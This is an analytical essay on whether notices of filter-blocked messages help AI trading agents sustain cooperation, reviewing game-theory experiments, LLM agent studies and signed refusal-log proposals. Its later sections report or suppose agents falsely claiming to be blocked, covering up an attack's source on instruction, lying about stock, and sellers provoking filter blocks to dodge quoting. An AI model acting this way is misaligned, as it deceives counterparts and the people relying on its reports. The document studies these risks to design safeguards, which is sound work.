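- With hidden intentions, the software switched each chosen move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players saw both resulting moves. They knew when their own move had changed, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate.
- With revealed intentions, the software made the same errors but also showed players what their partner had chosen.
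- In the third condition, there were no errors.

The table gives the rate of cooperation in the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

| Benefit-cost ratio | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions revealed | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Revealing intentions raised cooperation by 28 percentage points at the lower ratio and 16 at the higher one. Rand and colleagues treat the two right-hand columns as roughly equal, so revealing intentions restored about all the cooperation lost to errors.

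At the lower ratio, the gap appeared in the first round of a game, before any error had happened in that game. In that round, 75% of players cooperated when intentions were revealed and 54% when they were hidden. Players may have been reluctant to start cooperating when they expected accidents to look like betrayals. If traders react the same way, block notices could affect whether an agent discloses its first forecast as well as how it responds to a missing quote.

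When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players' next move matched the intended one in 82% of cases. Rand and colleagues also estimated that about 77% of players at the lower ratio and 69% at the higher one used strategies that ignored actual moves.

The comparison is limited because the new conditions had only two sessions each and the hidden-intention data came from an earlier experiment that matched players differently. Rand and colleagues cite a survey of almost 40,000 observations in which the matching method did not affect cooperation. The gap at the lower ratio is also too large for a modest difference between the groups to explain.

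### The minority who punished accidents

Some players still punished a partner they knew to be innocent. At the lower ratio, about 15% used a strategy that counted a round as bad if the partner either meant to defect or defected by accident. After two bad rounds in a row, they punished for two rounds. This strategy did not appear at the higher ratio, where about 19% were tolerant and retaliated only if the partner had both meant to defect and actually defected.

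Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for why players punish accidents, but their data can't distinguish between them. Players may dislike earning less than their partner, or they may expect the partner to defect next because the partner fears the accident will be misunderstood.

The dislike of earning less than a partner might matter less when a filter blocks a quote. In the experiment, a player whose cooperation was changed to defection saved the cost of cooperating. If the partner had cooperated, the accidental defector gained 3 and the partner lost 2, a gap of 5. A seller that has already paid to prepare its quote gains only 1 when a filter blocks it, while its partner still loses 2, so the gap is 3.

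People showed no sign of responding less to accidents as they gained experience. At the lower ratio, the share using both intentions and actual moves rose from 9% in the first four games to 19% in the last four. The strategy of punishing accidents earned an estimated 5.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the best strategies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People seem to hold a known accident against a stranger in a one-off deal more than against someone they deal with repeatedly. Rand and colleagues reanalysed a 2007 experiment by Charness and Levine in which people could reward someone after a single interaction. When both the intention and the outcome were good, 59% gave a reward, but only 28% did when a good intention led to a bad outcome. A buyer's agent that behaved like these people would give an honest but blocked seller less credit for its good intentions in a single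 purchase than in a weekly trade.

Wording can also change how deliberate an accident seems. In a follow-up with 96 online participants, Rand and colleagues described the same random process either as an error in carrying out a choice or as a lottery attached to it. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the bad outcome's intentionality at 2.27 with the error description and 3.33 with the lottery description. They judged a description rather than playing the game, but the result suggests that "a filter stopped this message" might lead to more forgiveness than "delivery of this message is subject to screening".

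### Sharing a signal without its cause

A generic error that reaches both traders is public, but the buyer cannot tell from it whether the seller did anything wrong. Aoyagi and colleagues tested public and private signals of this kind with 206 people at New York University. After each round, there was a 90% chance of another. The software carried out every move as chosen, but in two of the three conditions players saw only a signal of their partner's move, and that signal was wrong 10% of the time.

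| Condition | What each player saw | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The partner's actual move | 65% | 46% |
| Public | Both players' signals | 73% | 58% |
| Private | Only the signal about the partner | 61% | 46% |

Over all rounds, cooperation with private signals did not differ significantly from cooperation with perfect or public information, although theory had suggested that private signals would make cooperation much harder. The only significant difference was that cooperation was unexpectedly higher with noisy public information than with perfect information.

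This result doesn't contradict the large effect that Rand and colleagues found, because the two experiments changed different things. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, players who saw intentions knew for certain whether their partner had meant to defect. A public signal lets players know what the other has seen, which helps them agree on when to punish and when to stop, but it doesn't help them find out what happened. Suppose a partner cooperates 90% of the time, signals are wrong 10% of the time, and a bad signal arrives. The probability that the partner cooperated and produced a false signal is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that the partner defected and produced a true one is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that the partner defected is therefore 50%, whether the signal is public or private.

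In Rand and colleagues' two conditions with errors, both players always saw both resulting moves, and the conditions differed only in what players knew about the cause. Aoyagi and colleagues varied who saw the signal and kept its cause hidden until the game was over. Neither experiment included a player who learned the cause without the partner knowing they had learned it. A buyer is in that position when a marketplace sends a block notice only to the buyer.

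Public signals may still matter when cooperation is barely worthwhile. Xu and Zheng's *Private Monitoring Revisited* (2024) compared perfect, public and private signals at several payoff levels. People cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when the benefit-cost ratio was low. Aoyagi and colleagues used a ratio of 3.8, which may be why they found little difference. A generic error sent to both sides might therefore help the solvent traders at a ratio of 1.5, even though it doesn't reveal the cause.

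After every game, Aoyagi and colleagues also showed players the full history of real moves and signals, so players could learn how often a bad signal had been false. Traders rarely get such feedback, and a buyer's agent facing silent drops never gets to check its guesses this way.

### Leniency instead of information

People often overlook a bad outcome when they can't learn its cause. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), whose earlier experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* supplied the hidden-intention data, call a strategy lenient if it doesn't punish the first defection. In Rand and colleagues' analysis of the data, 81% of cooperative strategies were lenient at a benefit-cost ratio of 4, compared with 31% at 1.5. Showing intentions at the higher ratio reduced the lenient share to 59%, which suggests that some of the leniency had been meant to allow for accidents.

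Leniency was profitable at the higher ratio. When intentions were hidden, tit-for-two-tats would have earned an estimated 29.6 points against the mix of strategies people used, compared with 24.0 for grim punishment and 21.0 for constant defection. At the lower ratio, constant defection was the most common and most profitable strategy. Overlooking a missing quote is therefore likely to benefit a buyer only if trade is valuable enough and most sellers mean to cooperate.

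Aoyagi and colleagues found the same tendency. About a third of strategies were lenient when players saw real moves, compared with about half when they saw noisy public or private signals. With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy was a running tally, which about 20% of players used. The tally starts at 0, rises by 1 after a good signal, falls by 1 after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the tally is 0 or higher.

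A buyer's agent using this tally would stop sending forecasts if the first quote went missing. After two successful quotes, it would stop only after three silences in a row. Occasional blocks would then do little harm, but a seller could exploit the tally, as it could tit-for-two-tats, by starting with a quote and withholding every second one, which would never push the tally below 0.

In the published version of the study, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the efficiency lost to noise. That complicates the case for block notices, because better information may partly replace leniency instead of adding to it. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) observed this in an experiment where the correlation between the two players' signals depended on their moves. In theory, players could use the correlation to sustain cooperation, and a substantial number adapted their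 strategies to it. But cooperation was no higher than with independent signals, because players with independent signals were more lenient.

By the same logic, a notice should help most where counterparts would otherwise be unforgiving. This fits the smaller gain from revealed intentions at the higher ratio, where most cooperative players were already lenient.

Conversation is another substitute. Fehrler co-authored an experiment in which cooperation under noise was stable only if players could communicate before every round. Communication also made players more lenient and forgiving. Traders could communicate this way too if their filters let the messages through.

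### How a filter differs from these errors

In Rand and colleagues' experiment, errors could turn defection into cooperation as well as the reverse, so players couldn't be sure that a partner who cooperated had meant to. A filter can block a quote but can't create one, so a buyer who receives a quote knows the seller sent it. Even when the causes of missing quotes are hidden, then, buyers have somewhat better information than the players did. But accidental cooperation could also help players end a feud, and traders behind a filter don't have that help. Because these differences have opposite effects, the 28-point gain could overstate or understate how much notices would help traders.

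A notice that a message was blocked also reveals less than disclosing the intention behind it would, since the message may have been hostile. The people whose responses followed intentions 82% of the time had no such doubt, so notices would probably have a weaker effect.

The laboratory was also simpler in that players knew the exact error rate and the software reported intentions, so nobody could lie about them. The error rate of 1/8 was higher than most of the block rates considered so far. When errors are rarer, players have less to gain from learning their cause.

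### Language models after a defection

Agents built on language models may respond quite differently from people and from one another. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four models in a prisoner's dilemma, pairing each model with a copy of itself. The researchers assigned the outcome of the previous round instead of letting the agents play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's decision before choosing its next move. In a separate experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation.

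The agent that cooperated while the other defected is in much the same position as a buyer that sent its forecast and got no quote. The table shows how often this agent cooperated in the next round, first after a plain apology and then in the experiment that allowed compensation, whether or not the other agent offered any. The last column covers only cases where the other agent compensated it.

| Model | Wronged agent cooperated after a plain apology | Wronged agent cooperated when compensation was possible | Both cooperated after compensation |
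|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 58 of 60 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 21 of 60 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 32 of 60 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 1 of 60 | 1 of 30 |

Given the same history, trade could therefore continue or stop depending on which model runs the buyer's agent. In the compensation experiment, GPT-5.5 would nearly always give a seller whose quote was blocked another chance, while Mistral almost never would.

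Compensation seems to have worked for Gemini. Mutual cooperation followed all eight payments, whereas the wronged agent defected in 18 of the 22 cases without a payment. For Claude, mutual cooperation was less common with compensation (3 of 14 cases) than without it (9 of 16). But the agents chose for themselves whether to pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues treat such patterns as associations, not effects. The payments changed only the penalties that the agents saw before their next move, since the experiment ended there.

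GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved much like players of contrite tit-for-tat. After defecting against a cooperative partner and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%. They rarely apologised when they had cooperated, so they might not apologise for a quote that a filter blocked.

Claude sometimes got the game wrong in its messages, proposing to "cooperate" by having both agents choose Option A, which was defection. An agent that can mislabel its own move could also misreport why its quote is missing, which is a reason to send block notices in a fixed format instead of letting the model write them.

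Every defection in this study was deliberate. The prompt stated that the agent had chosen its move, so the results show how models respond to apparent bad faith. They are a reasonable guide to how a buyer's agent would respond if it interpreted silence as defection, but not to how it would respond if it knew about the filter.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, also found large differences between models. They used a stag hunt, in which each of four agents chooses stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10; otherwise, any agent that chose stag gets nothing. An agent that chooses hare always gets 3. Before choosing, each agent broadcasts one word to the others.

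The researchers made one agent always broadcast "stag" and then choose hare. Among the other agents, the share choosing stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game in all 32 of their trials, while Llama and Qwen did so in only 5 of 28. Llama and Qwen seem more lenient, but the experiment can't show whether Mixtral and DeepSeek were using grim punishment or tit-for-tat. The dishonest agent never cooperated, so a player using either strategy would have kept choosing hare. Distinguishing the two strategies would require a partner that fails only occasionally, as an honest seller behind a filter does.

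When the dishonest agent chose hare only half the time, the others' cooperation fell more slowly, from 97% in the first round to 48% in the fifth. The dishonest agent's failures were irregular, like a filter's, but far more frequent, and the other agents got no explanation for them.

### Telling agents that messages are hidden

The same study included a comparison that is closer to a disclosed block. El Mir and colleagues ran groups with no dishonest agent and limited which words each agent could see. In a ring, agents saw only their two neighbours' words. In a star, the central agent saw every word and the others saw only the central agent's word. They told some groups about the limits but not others. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents chose stag.

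| Which words agents could see | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Neighbours' only (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Centre's only, except for the centre (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that disclosure caused the damage, because agents who knew messages were hidden began to worry about what the unseen players intended. If so, telling a buyer's agent about a filter could make it trust the seller less, even when the missing messages are harmless.

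However, the groups' prompts also differed in other ways, which makes this conclusion less clear. Agents who knew about the limits also received an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which invites suspicion. The prompts for the other groups left out the number of players and the past moves of players whose words an agent couldn't see.

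Leaving out the number of players may itself have affected cooperation. In a standard version of the game, where everyone saw every word and the prompt didn't mention visibility, all four agents chose stag in 77% of rounds. In the nearly identical game in the table's top right cell, cooperation was 100%. Nothing was hidden there either, and the only change El Mir and colleagues describe is the missing player count. With just 20 trials per condition, some of the difference could be chance.

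The disclosure also differed from a block notice, which reports one event and gives its cause. It announced a permanent limit on what agents could see, without giving a reason or reporting any particular missing message. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a general announcement that a marketplace filters messages. Such an announcement makes a well-calibrated buyer's inference more accurate, as explained earlier, but these results suggest that it could also deter a language model from trading.

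### How to test block notices directly

None of these experiments varies whether a counterpart learns that a filter stopped a message. A direct test could use the solvent trade, with b = 3, c = 2, a continuation probability δ of 7/8 and a filter that stops 1/8 of ordinary messages. Those values would keep the results comparable with Rand and colleagues'. By the formulas in the previous section, which leave out hostile messages, grim punishment can sustain cooperation at these values with notices but not without them. It requires δ to be at least 0.76 with notices and 0.995 without.

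In each round, a seller's agent would choose to send an ordinary message, withhold it or send a hostile one. The hostile option is essential, because without it a true notice would reveal the seller's intention completely. The filter would stop most hostile messages and some ordinary ones. The researchers would then assign pairs of agents at random to conditions that differ in two respects:

- After a block, the buyer receives nothing, a generic error or a block notice.
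- The seller either learns of the block or keeps a record that shows its message as sent.

Together these make six conditions. Comparing them would show whether notifying the buyer still helps when the seller already knows about the block, as contrite tit-for-tat requires. A seventh condition, in which the buyer also learns what the seller meant to send, would show how much of the benefit of knowing the seller's intentions can be achieved with a notice alone.

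Everything else in the prompts should stay the same, including the description of the filter and its block rate. Otherwise the experiment would mix up the effect of a notice with the effect of learning that a filter exists. The prompts should also not ask whether cooperating is safe.

The main result would be how often the buyer sends its forecast in the round after a missing message. The researchers should also ask the buyer's agent how likely it thinks each cause is, and compare its answers with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. An agent might estimate the causes correctly and still retaliate, as some of Rand and colleagues' players did, or it might treat every notice as proof of an attack. Better wording of the notices might help an agent that misreads them, but would do little to change one that is inclined to punish. The seller's choices matter too, because it may withhold more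 often when it can blame silent drops.

Detecting a rise in cooperation from 50% to 60% with 80% power would take about 390 independent pairs per condition, far more than the 20 trials per condition in the stag hunt. The goods, names and wording would have to vary between pairs, because a model at a low temperature setting (which makes its output less random) gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Buyers and sellers should also run on different models, as they often would in a real marketplace.

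## False claims of having been blocked

The earlier calculations of what notices are worth assume that the notices are true. With b = 3, c = 2 and a 5% block rate, two solvent traders that excuse every true notice each average 0.85 per round. But if the seller's own software writes the notice, as it would when passing on a provider's stop reason as text, the seller can withhold its quote and send the same words, saving c each time. If the buyer always excuses the notice, a seller that does this every round averages 2.85 per round, while the buyer loses 2. Making the traders more patient doesn't help, because the buyer never retaliates. If the buyer starts doing the same, both sides send false notices every round and trade stops.

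### Why a free excuse proves nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Suppose a buyer treats a seller that says "a filter stopped my quote" more kindly than one that stays silent. Sellers whose quotes were blocked will send that message, but so will sellers that withheld their quotes, so the buyer learns nothing from it. Mittal applies the same reasoning to agents that advertise their skills. If claims are free and unverified, weak providers make the same claims as strong ones, and callers can do no better than treat them alike.

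In repeated games, the reasoning applies to perfect public equilibria, in which players base their moves only on what both have seen and neither can gain by deviating at any point. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) note in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* that free messages leave this set of equilibria unchanged. If one message earned its sender better treatment than another, every sender would choose it, whatever they had done. At a 10% block rate and δ = 0.875, grim punishment sustains cooperation only with true notices. A notice that the seller can write for itself therefore does no more to sustain cooperation than having no notice.

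Free messages can do more under private monitoring, where each side sees something different. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, use the example of firms that secretly cut prices, where a firm's own sales are an imperfect indication of its rivals' discounts. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they observed, and prove folk theorems for them. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, proves a folk theorem for three or more players who communicate through public messages. He also shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

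In these messages, players report what they saw, whereas a sender claiming to have been blocked is describing its own actions. In the solvent trade, the equivalent of these messages is the buyer's report that no quote arrived. An agreement can be designed so that the buyer gains nothing by misreporting this, but a seller explaining its own silence nearly always has something to gain from giving the more favorable explanation.

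Agents need an incentive to report honestly even when they are reporting on the other side. If reporting a missing quote led both sides to withhold for five weeks, the buyer would suffer too, and might pretend that the quote had arrived. Compte finds that cooperation can be less efficient when signals are imperfect and honest reporting has to be made worthwhile. He also shows that players can deter cheating with less loss of efficiency if they wait before revealing what they saw. The solvent buyer could, for example, report once a quarter instead of every week.

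### What people did with a free excuse

The theory assumes that players lie whenever lying benefits them. If most people are honest and expect others to be, unverified messages could work almost as well as verified ones. Arechar and colleagues tested this with 312 people at the University of Nottingham. They used the same game, error rate and continuation probability as Rand and colleagues' condition with hidden intentions, except that cooperating gave the partner either 3 or 4 instead of 3 or 8.

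In half of the sessions, players also sent a message with each move, either "I chose A" or "I chose B", and the messages always arrived unchanged. So if a player saw a defection together with a claim of cooperation, either the defection was an accident or the claim was a lie.

| Benefit to partner | Messages | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 39% | 25% |
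| 3 | Yes | 28% | 21% |
| 4 | No | 47% | 33% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 44% |

Messages clearly helped at the higher benefit. At the lower one, the fall in first-round cooperation was only marginally significant, and the overall fall was not. The published version, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg, 2017), states more firmly that communication reduced overall cooperation when returns were low. At the least, messages did not raise cooperation there, although accurately revealing intentions had raised it by 28 percentage points at the same benefit-cost ratio in Rand and colleagues' experiment.

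Most messages were honest, with 68% matching the chosen move at the lower benefit and 78% at the higher one. But these figures include people who cooperated and so had no reason to lie. Among players who chose to defect, about 40% claimed to have cooperated, and more than half did so the first time they defected. Over 90% of participants lied at least once.

A buyer that receives an excuse needs to know how often excuses are true. Defections that came with a claim of cooperation were real accidents only 8% of the time at the lower benefit and 24% at the higher benefit.

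Players seem to have taken this into account. The table shows how often they cooperated after a partner defected, depending on what the partner said about the defection and what the partner had done in the previous round.

| Partner's previous round | Partner's message with the defection | Forgave, benefit 3 | Forgave, benefit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated and said so | "I cooperated" | 31% | 52% |
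| Cooperated and said so | "I defected" | 14% | 32% |
| Defected but claimed to have cooperated | "I cooperated" | 7% | 16% |

After a good round, players who claimed an accident were forgiven 17 to 20 percentage points more often than players who admitted defecting. A second consecutive claim of an accident was forgiven less often than a single admission. If buyers' agents behaved like this, an honest seller whose filter blocked the same quote two weeks in a row would lose most of the buyers' goodwill.

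At the lower benefit, the most profitable strategy was to always defect and always claim to have cooperated. It earned 0.39 points per round, compared with 0.25 for always defecting and admitting it. At the higher benefit, a lenient cooperative strategy did best, earning 1.14 points against 0.99 for the constant liars. But constant defectors who admitted it outnumbered those who lied, by 30% to 17% at the lower benefit and 21% to 6% at the higher. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying psychologically difficult. An AI agent may have been trained to be honest, but its owner may also instruct it to say whatever gets the best price, so the human lying rate is a weak guide to how often AI agents will lie.

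In 100 rounds of the earlier one-round example, the seller withholds in 5 and the filter blocks a message in 1.84. If withholding sellers falsely claimed a block at this 40% rate, and every blocked seller reported the block, there would be 2 false claims for every 1.84 true ones. Only 48% of claimed blocks would be real, and 24% would involve an ordinary quote, compared with 51% when notices are attested.

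Players in the experiment also had to choose their message before they knew whether an error had occurred. A seller can wait to explain a missing quote until it knows what the buyer has seen, so it can more easily claim a block only when the buyer would believe it.

### Copying the outcome that chance would produce

People may take advantage of chance without telling an outright lie. In *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) asked people to divide $20 with a partner. With a known probability, a random division replaced theirs. For one group of 29 deciders, the random division gave the partner either $1 or $19, with equal odds. Everyone in the room learned who had received what, but the partner couldn't tell whether the division was random or the decider's choice.

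When chance never intervened, 69% of deciders split the money equally and 3% gave $1. When it intervened 75% of the time, 34% split equally and 48% gave $1. In a second group, chance gave the partner either nothing or the full $20. More of those deciders gave nothing as chance intervened more often, and none gave $1. People who wanted their choice to pass for chance thus gave exactly what chance could have given.

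A seller that wants to pretend a filter blocked it can imitate whatever a real block produces, whether that is silence or a standard error. A fixed format for notices prevents a model from misdescribing a block by accident, but it also gives a dishonest sender a template to copy.

The lowest nonzero probability of intervention that Andreoni and Bernheim tested was 25%, far above most of the block rates considered so far. Their theory also predicts that fewer people will blame chance for their own choices as interventions become rarer, with the share approaching zero. A filter that blocks 1% of all messages should therefore provide less cover than these results suggest. The cover could still be considerable for a topic on which the filter blocks nearly everything, as Fable 5's filter did with biology at launch.

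### Agents that take each other's word

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 recorded runs of language-model agents. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own files and tools, which the others couldn't see. The 488 scenarios ranged from shared legal work to contract negotiations. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

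In these runs, the researchers found no case of an agent fetching a source again or repeating a query to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid calculations, but they checked facts only when the system around them forced them to, such as when an automated comparison failed a software release.

One exchange came close to a false claim of being blocked. Several agents had to find the winner of the 2026 football World Cup, and only one had web access. That agent told another that its attempts to look up the result "were blocked". The sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran, had in fact refused two calls to its built-in browsing tool. But the agent never tried its command line, which could also reach the web. In a similar run, a different agent used the command line and found the answer.

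The claim was probably sincere, and partly true. A seller that hit a filter once could wrongly conclude that it can't quote at all, and make a similar claim to a buyer's agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that such false claims can spread until every agent agrees that nobody has access, and none tries again.

Agents also wrote that documents were "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, an outside observer cannot tell whether such a false claim is deliberate deception without the logs of what the agent did. The solvent buyer doesn't have the seller's logs, so it has the same problem with a claimed block.

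Some agents misled others because they had instructions to do so. In simulated security incidents, agents with a private memo ordering a cover-up reported a decoy computer as the source of an attack, even after another agent had sent them evidence of the true source. Agents that suspected deception were sometimes still misled. In one sale of tents, the merchant's agent offered only two and said the rest had to wait for a restock, although 40 were in the warehouse. The shopper's agent noticed that a public shipping list contradicted this and asked about it, but accepted the explanation and bought nothing.

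These results make it plausible that a buyer's agent would believe most claims of having been blocked, but they do not show it, because the study was not about output filters. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks, and they make no claims about how often each failure occurs. Even a more careful buyer might not do much better. It can fetch a disputed document again, but it has nothing to fetch when a seller claims that its own filter stopped a quote. Either someone else has to make the block checkable, or the buyer has to use a rule that works without checking.

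### Counting notices

One such rule excuses notices up to a limit. Suppose the block rate is 5%, and the buyer excuses up to 10 notices in 100 rounds but stops trading at the eleventh. An honest seller expects 5 blocks. If blocks are independent, it has about a 1.1% chance of more than 10.

A dishonest seller can hide about five defections in the gap between 5 and 10. With c = 2, this adds about 10 points over 100 rounds to the 85 that an honest seller would earn, a gain of 12%. The buyer loses about 14 points. The seller can do somewhat better by making its false claims only in weeks when acetone prices are rising and a firm quote is unusually costly.

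Chance matters less over a longer period, which is one reason waiting can help, as in Compte's model. Over 1,000 rounds, the buyer could set the limit at 66 notices with the same 1.1% risk to an honest seller. A cheat could then hide about 16 defections, or 1.6% of rounds instead of 5%. But 1,000 rounds of weekly trading take 19 years, and the buyer would have no protection from a seller that cheated early and left.

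The rule also depends heavily on the block rate. If the true rate were 10%, an honest seller would exceed the 100-round limit 42% of the time. If it were 2%, a dishonest seller could hide eight defections. A filter that kept stopping the same weekly quote would use up an honest seller's allowance in 10 weeks, and the next block would end the relationship. A buyer could count repeated blocks of the same quote as one, but a dishonest seller would then claim that all its blocks were repeats.

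### Making a block cost something

Another approach is to charge the seller for every claimed block, true or false. A seller that withholds its quote saves c but pays the fee f. A seller that sends its quote pays c, and pays the fee only if the filter stops the quote. Honesty is therefore at least as good if:

f ≥ c ÷ (1 − ε)

With c = 2 and a 5% block rate, the fee has to be at least about 2.11. At that minimum, an honest seller pays an average of 0.11 per round, which reduces its payoff from 0.85 to about 0.74. The buyer doesn't have to judge whether any claim is true.

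If the buyer receives the fee, the money stays within the trading relationship, but the buyer gains from every block and might word its requests so that innocent replies trigger the filter. If the marketplace receives the fee and also runs the filter, it has a reason to block more.

Contrite tit-for-tat works on a similar principle without payments. It left honest traders with 0.82 per round, more than a fee paid to a third party did. A seller gains nothing from a false excuse, because either way it has to send its next quote without getting a forecast in return.

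### What a signed notice proves

An attested notice prevents a supplier's agent from simply making up a block, because a party the agent doesn't control has to sign it. The signature adds little if the supplier's own company runs the chemistry classifier and holds the signing key, since the company could tell its agent to withhold the quote and then sign a false notice.

The most detailed current proposal is Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it. SCITT is an architecture for registering signed statements in a log that can only be added to. Kamimura's scheme works as follows:

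1. When an AI system receives a request, it creates an "attempt" record before any safety check. The record contains a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it.
2. After processing the request, the system creates a second record that refers to the first and says "deny", "generate" or "error".
3. The system signs both records and registers them in the log, which returns receipts.
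4. Anyone checking a refusal verifies the signatures and receipts, and confirms that the "deny" record matches an earlier attempt.

An attempt without an outcome is visible in the log, so a system can't register requests and then leave out the results unnoticed. The scheme also separates policy decisions from technical failures, unlike A2A's "failed" state. Kamimura acknowledges that a valid record shows that a system claimed to have refused a request, and when, but not that the refusal was correct or that the system generated nothing outside the log.

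It would have further gaps as a block notice for the solvent trade. "Deny" means that the AI system declined to produce content, whether the model itself refused or a separate filter stopped it. A "deny" record would therefore rule out a crash but not withholding. The buyer also couldn't match the prompt's hash to its own request, because the seller's prompt would contain instructions the buyer has never seen. A dishonest seller might present a genuine "deny" record from another customer's order. The format allows extra fields, so a marketplace could add the name of the filter and the buyer's request number. As of October 2026, Kamimura knew of no implementations outside his own organisation.

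*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes signed summaries of refusals by agent systems. These summaries could go into the same kind of log. According to Kamimura, the work covers steps that an agent system refused to take and protection against the reuse of old records. That makes it closer to the case of an agent that was asked for a quote, though a summary still establishes only what its signer reported.

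Secure hardware can replace some of this trust in the signer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an agent and an open-source filter inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can sign a statement about the code it ran. Anyone can check the signature offline. The team built this for OpenClaw agents to counter developers who falsely advertise their safety measures.

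The resulting proof shows that a particular filter ran before a response was generated. It covers only messages that arrive, because a blocked quote leaves no response to attach the proof to. To produce a block notice, the hardware would also have to sign the filter's verdict and the number of the buyer's request. The buyer would then know that a specific program had rejected a text, without relying on the seller's word.

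| Notice | Who vouches for it | What it shows if valid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the seller's agent | Nobody else | That the seller sent an excuse | Whether any block happened |
| Kamimura's "deny" record | The AI system and the log | That a system recorded a refusal at a given time | Whether a filter or the model refused, and whose request it was |
| Jin and colleagues' proof | Secure hardware | That a known filter ran before a response | Anything about messages that never arrived |
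| Hardware-signed verdict (hypothetical) | Secure hardware | That a known filter rejected a text for this request | Why the seller wrote that text |
| Notice from a marketplace that runs the filter | The marketplace | That the marketplace reports a block | Whether the marketplace is honest, and why the seller wrote the text |

### Whether to trust the operator

The party that signs notices may have reasons to misreport. A marketplace that earns commission from a large supplier could excuse that supplier's missing quotes by falsely reporting them as blocked. A model provider might prefer to report a block as a technical error, because block notices draw attention to its filter's mistakes. Missing notices would particularly hurt honest sellers, since the buyer would probably assume they were withholding quotes.

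Mittal considers the same problem for parties that certify agents' skills. Certifiers could publish tests that others can repeat, instead of asking for trust. They could put their statements in a public log, as Certificate Transparency does for the certificates that identify websites. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if an audit found inflated results. Mittal relies most on having callers compare a certifier's predictions with how well the certified agents perform.

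That check works poorly for block notices. A caller that hires an agent with an inflated rating will eventually see the agent fail, but a buyer never sees the quote that a filter supposedly stopped. Repeating the test is also difficult, because it requires the same version of the filter and the blocked text, which the filter was meant to keep from getting out. An independent auditor with access to both could check a sample of blocks. Without one, a bond would help little, since nobody could show that a notice was false.

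A log helps with a different kind of dishonesty by making it hard for the operator to change its account later or backdate a notice. But whoever runs the log could dishonestly show different records to different parties, so Kamimura suggests registering with several logs. His scheme doesn't protect against an AI system that colludes with whoever runs the log. Mittal likewise accepts that collusion between a provider and its certifier can be advantageous in the short run.

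Secure hardware makes it harder for the operator to invent blocks, because it signs a verdict only if the filter has run. The operator could still fail to pass the verdict on. The buyer would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### Blocks that the sender provokes

A seller that doesn't want to quote a price can deliberately write a message that the filter is certain to stop. The notice of the block is then genuine although the seller has defected, so even a perfectly honest operator can't prevent this tactic. None of the 20 failures in Shekkizhar and colleagues' classification covers it, so there is little evidence of how often agents would use it.

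Deliberately triggering a filter would probably be easy. One suspicious sentence may be enough, whereas getting harmful text past a filter takes skill. For example, a seller that knew one of ChannelGuard's attack phrases could copy it into a quote, and might even avoid the work of preparing a real offer.

In the one-round example, a true notice of a block meant that the seller had not withheld a quote. If one in five withholding sellers provoked a block instead of staying silent, 35% of notices would come from sellers that had chosen not to quote. If all of them did, the share would be 73%, compared with 64% after silence in the original example. If enough sellers provoked blocks, a true notice would be no better for a seller's reputation than silence.

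Sellers that provoke a block face some penalty when buyers treat the notice as a possible sign of an attack. The operator can add another by suspending senders that its filter blocks too often. But both penalties also fall on honest sellers with poorly calibrated filters.

An auditor that reads the blocked text could catch crude attempts to trigger a block, such as a quote with an irrelevant line about nerve agents. The notice would have to include a hash of that text so that nobody could later show the auditor a different version. Kamimura's "deny" record has no standard field for this, though a marketplace could add one. A careful seller could still avoid detection by writing a plausible description of the acetone's purity and uses that resembles something dangerous.

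The marketplace could instead give a blocked seller a second chance to quote through a form with fields only for price, purity grade and delivery date. The operator would have to check in advance that ordinary values in these fields pass the filter. If they do, an earlier block no longer explains why the seller hasn't quoted. This would work for simple purchases, but not for technical advice or other messages that don't fit a form.

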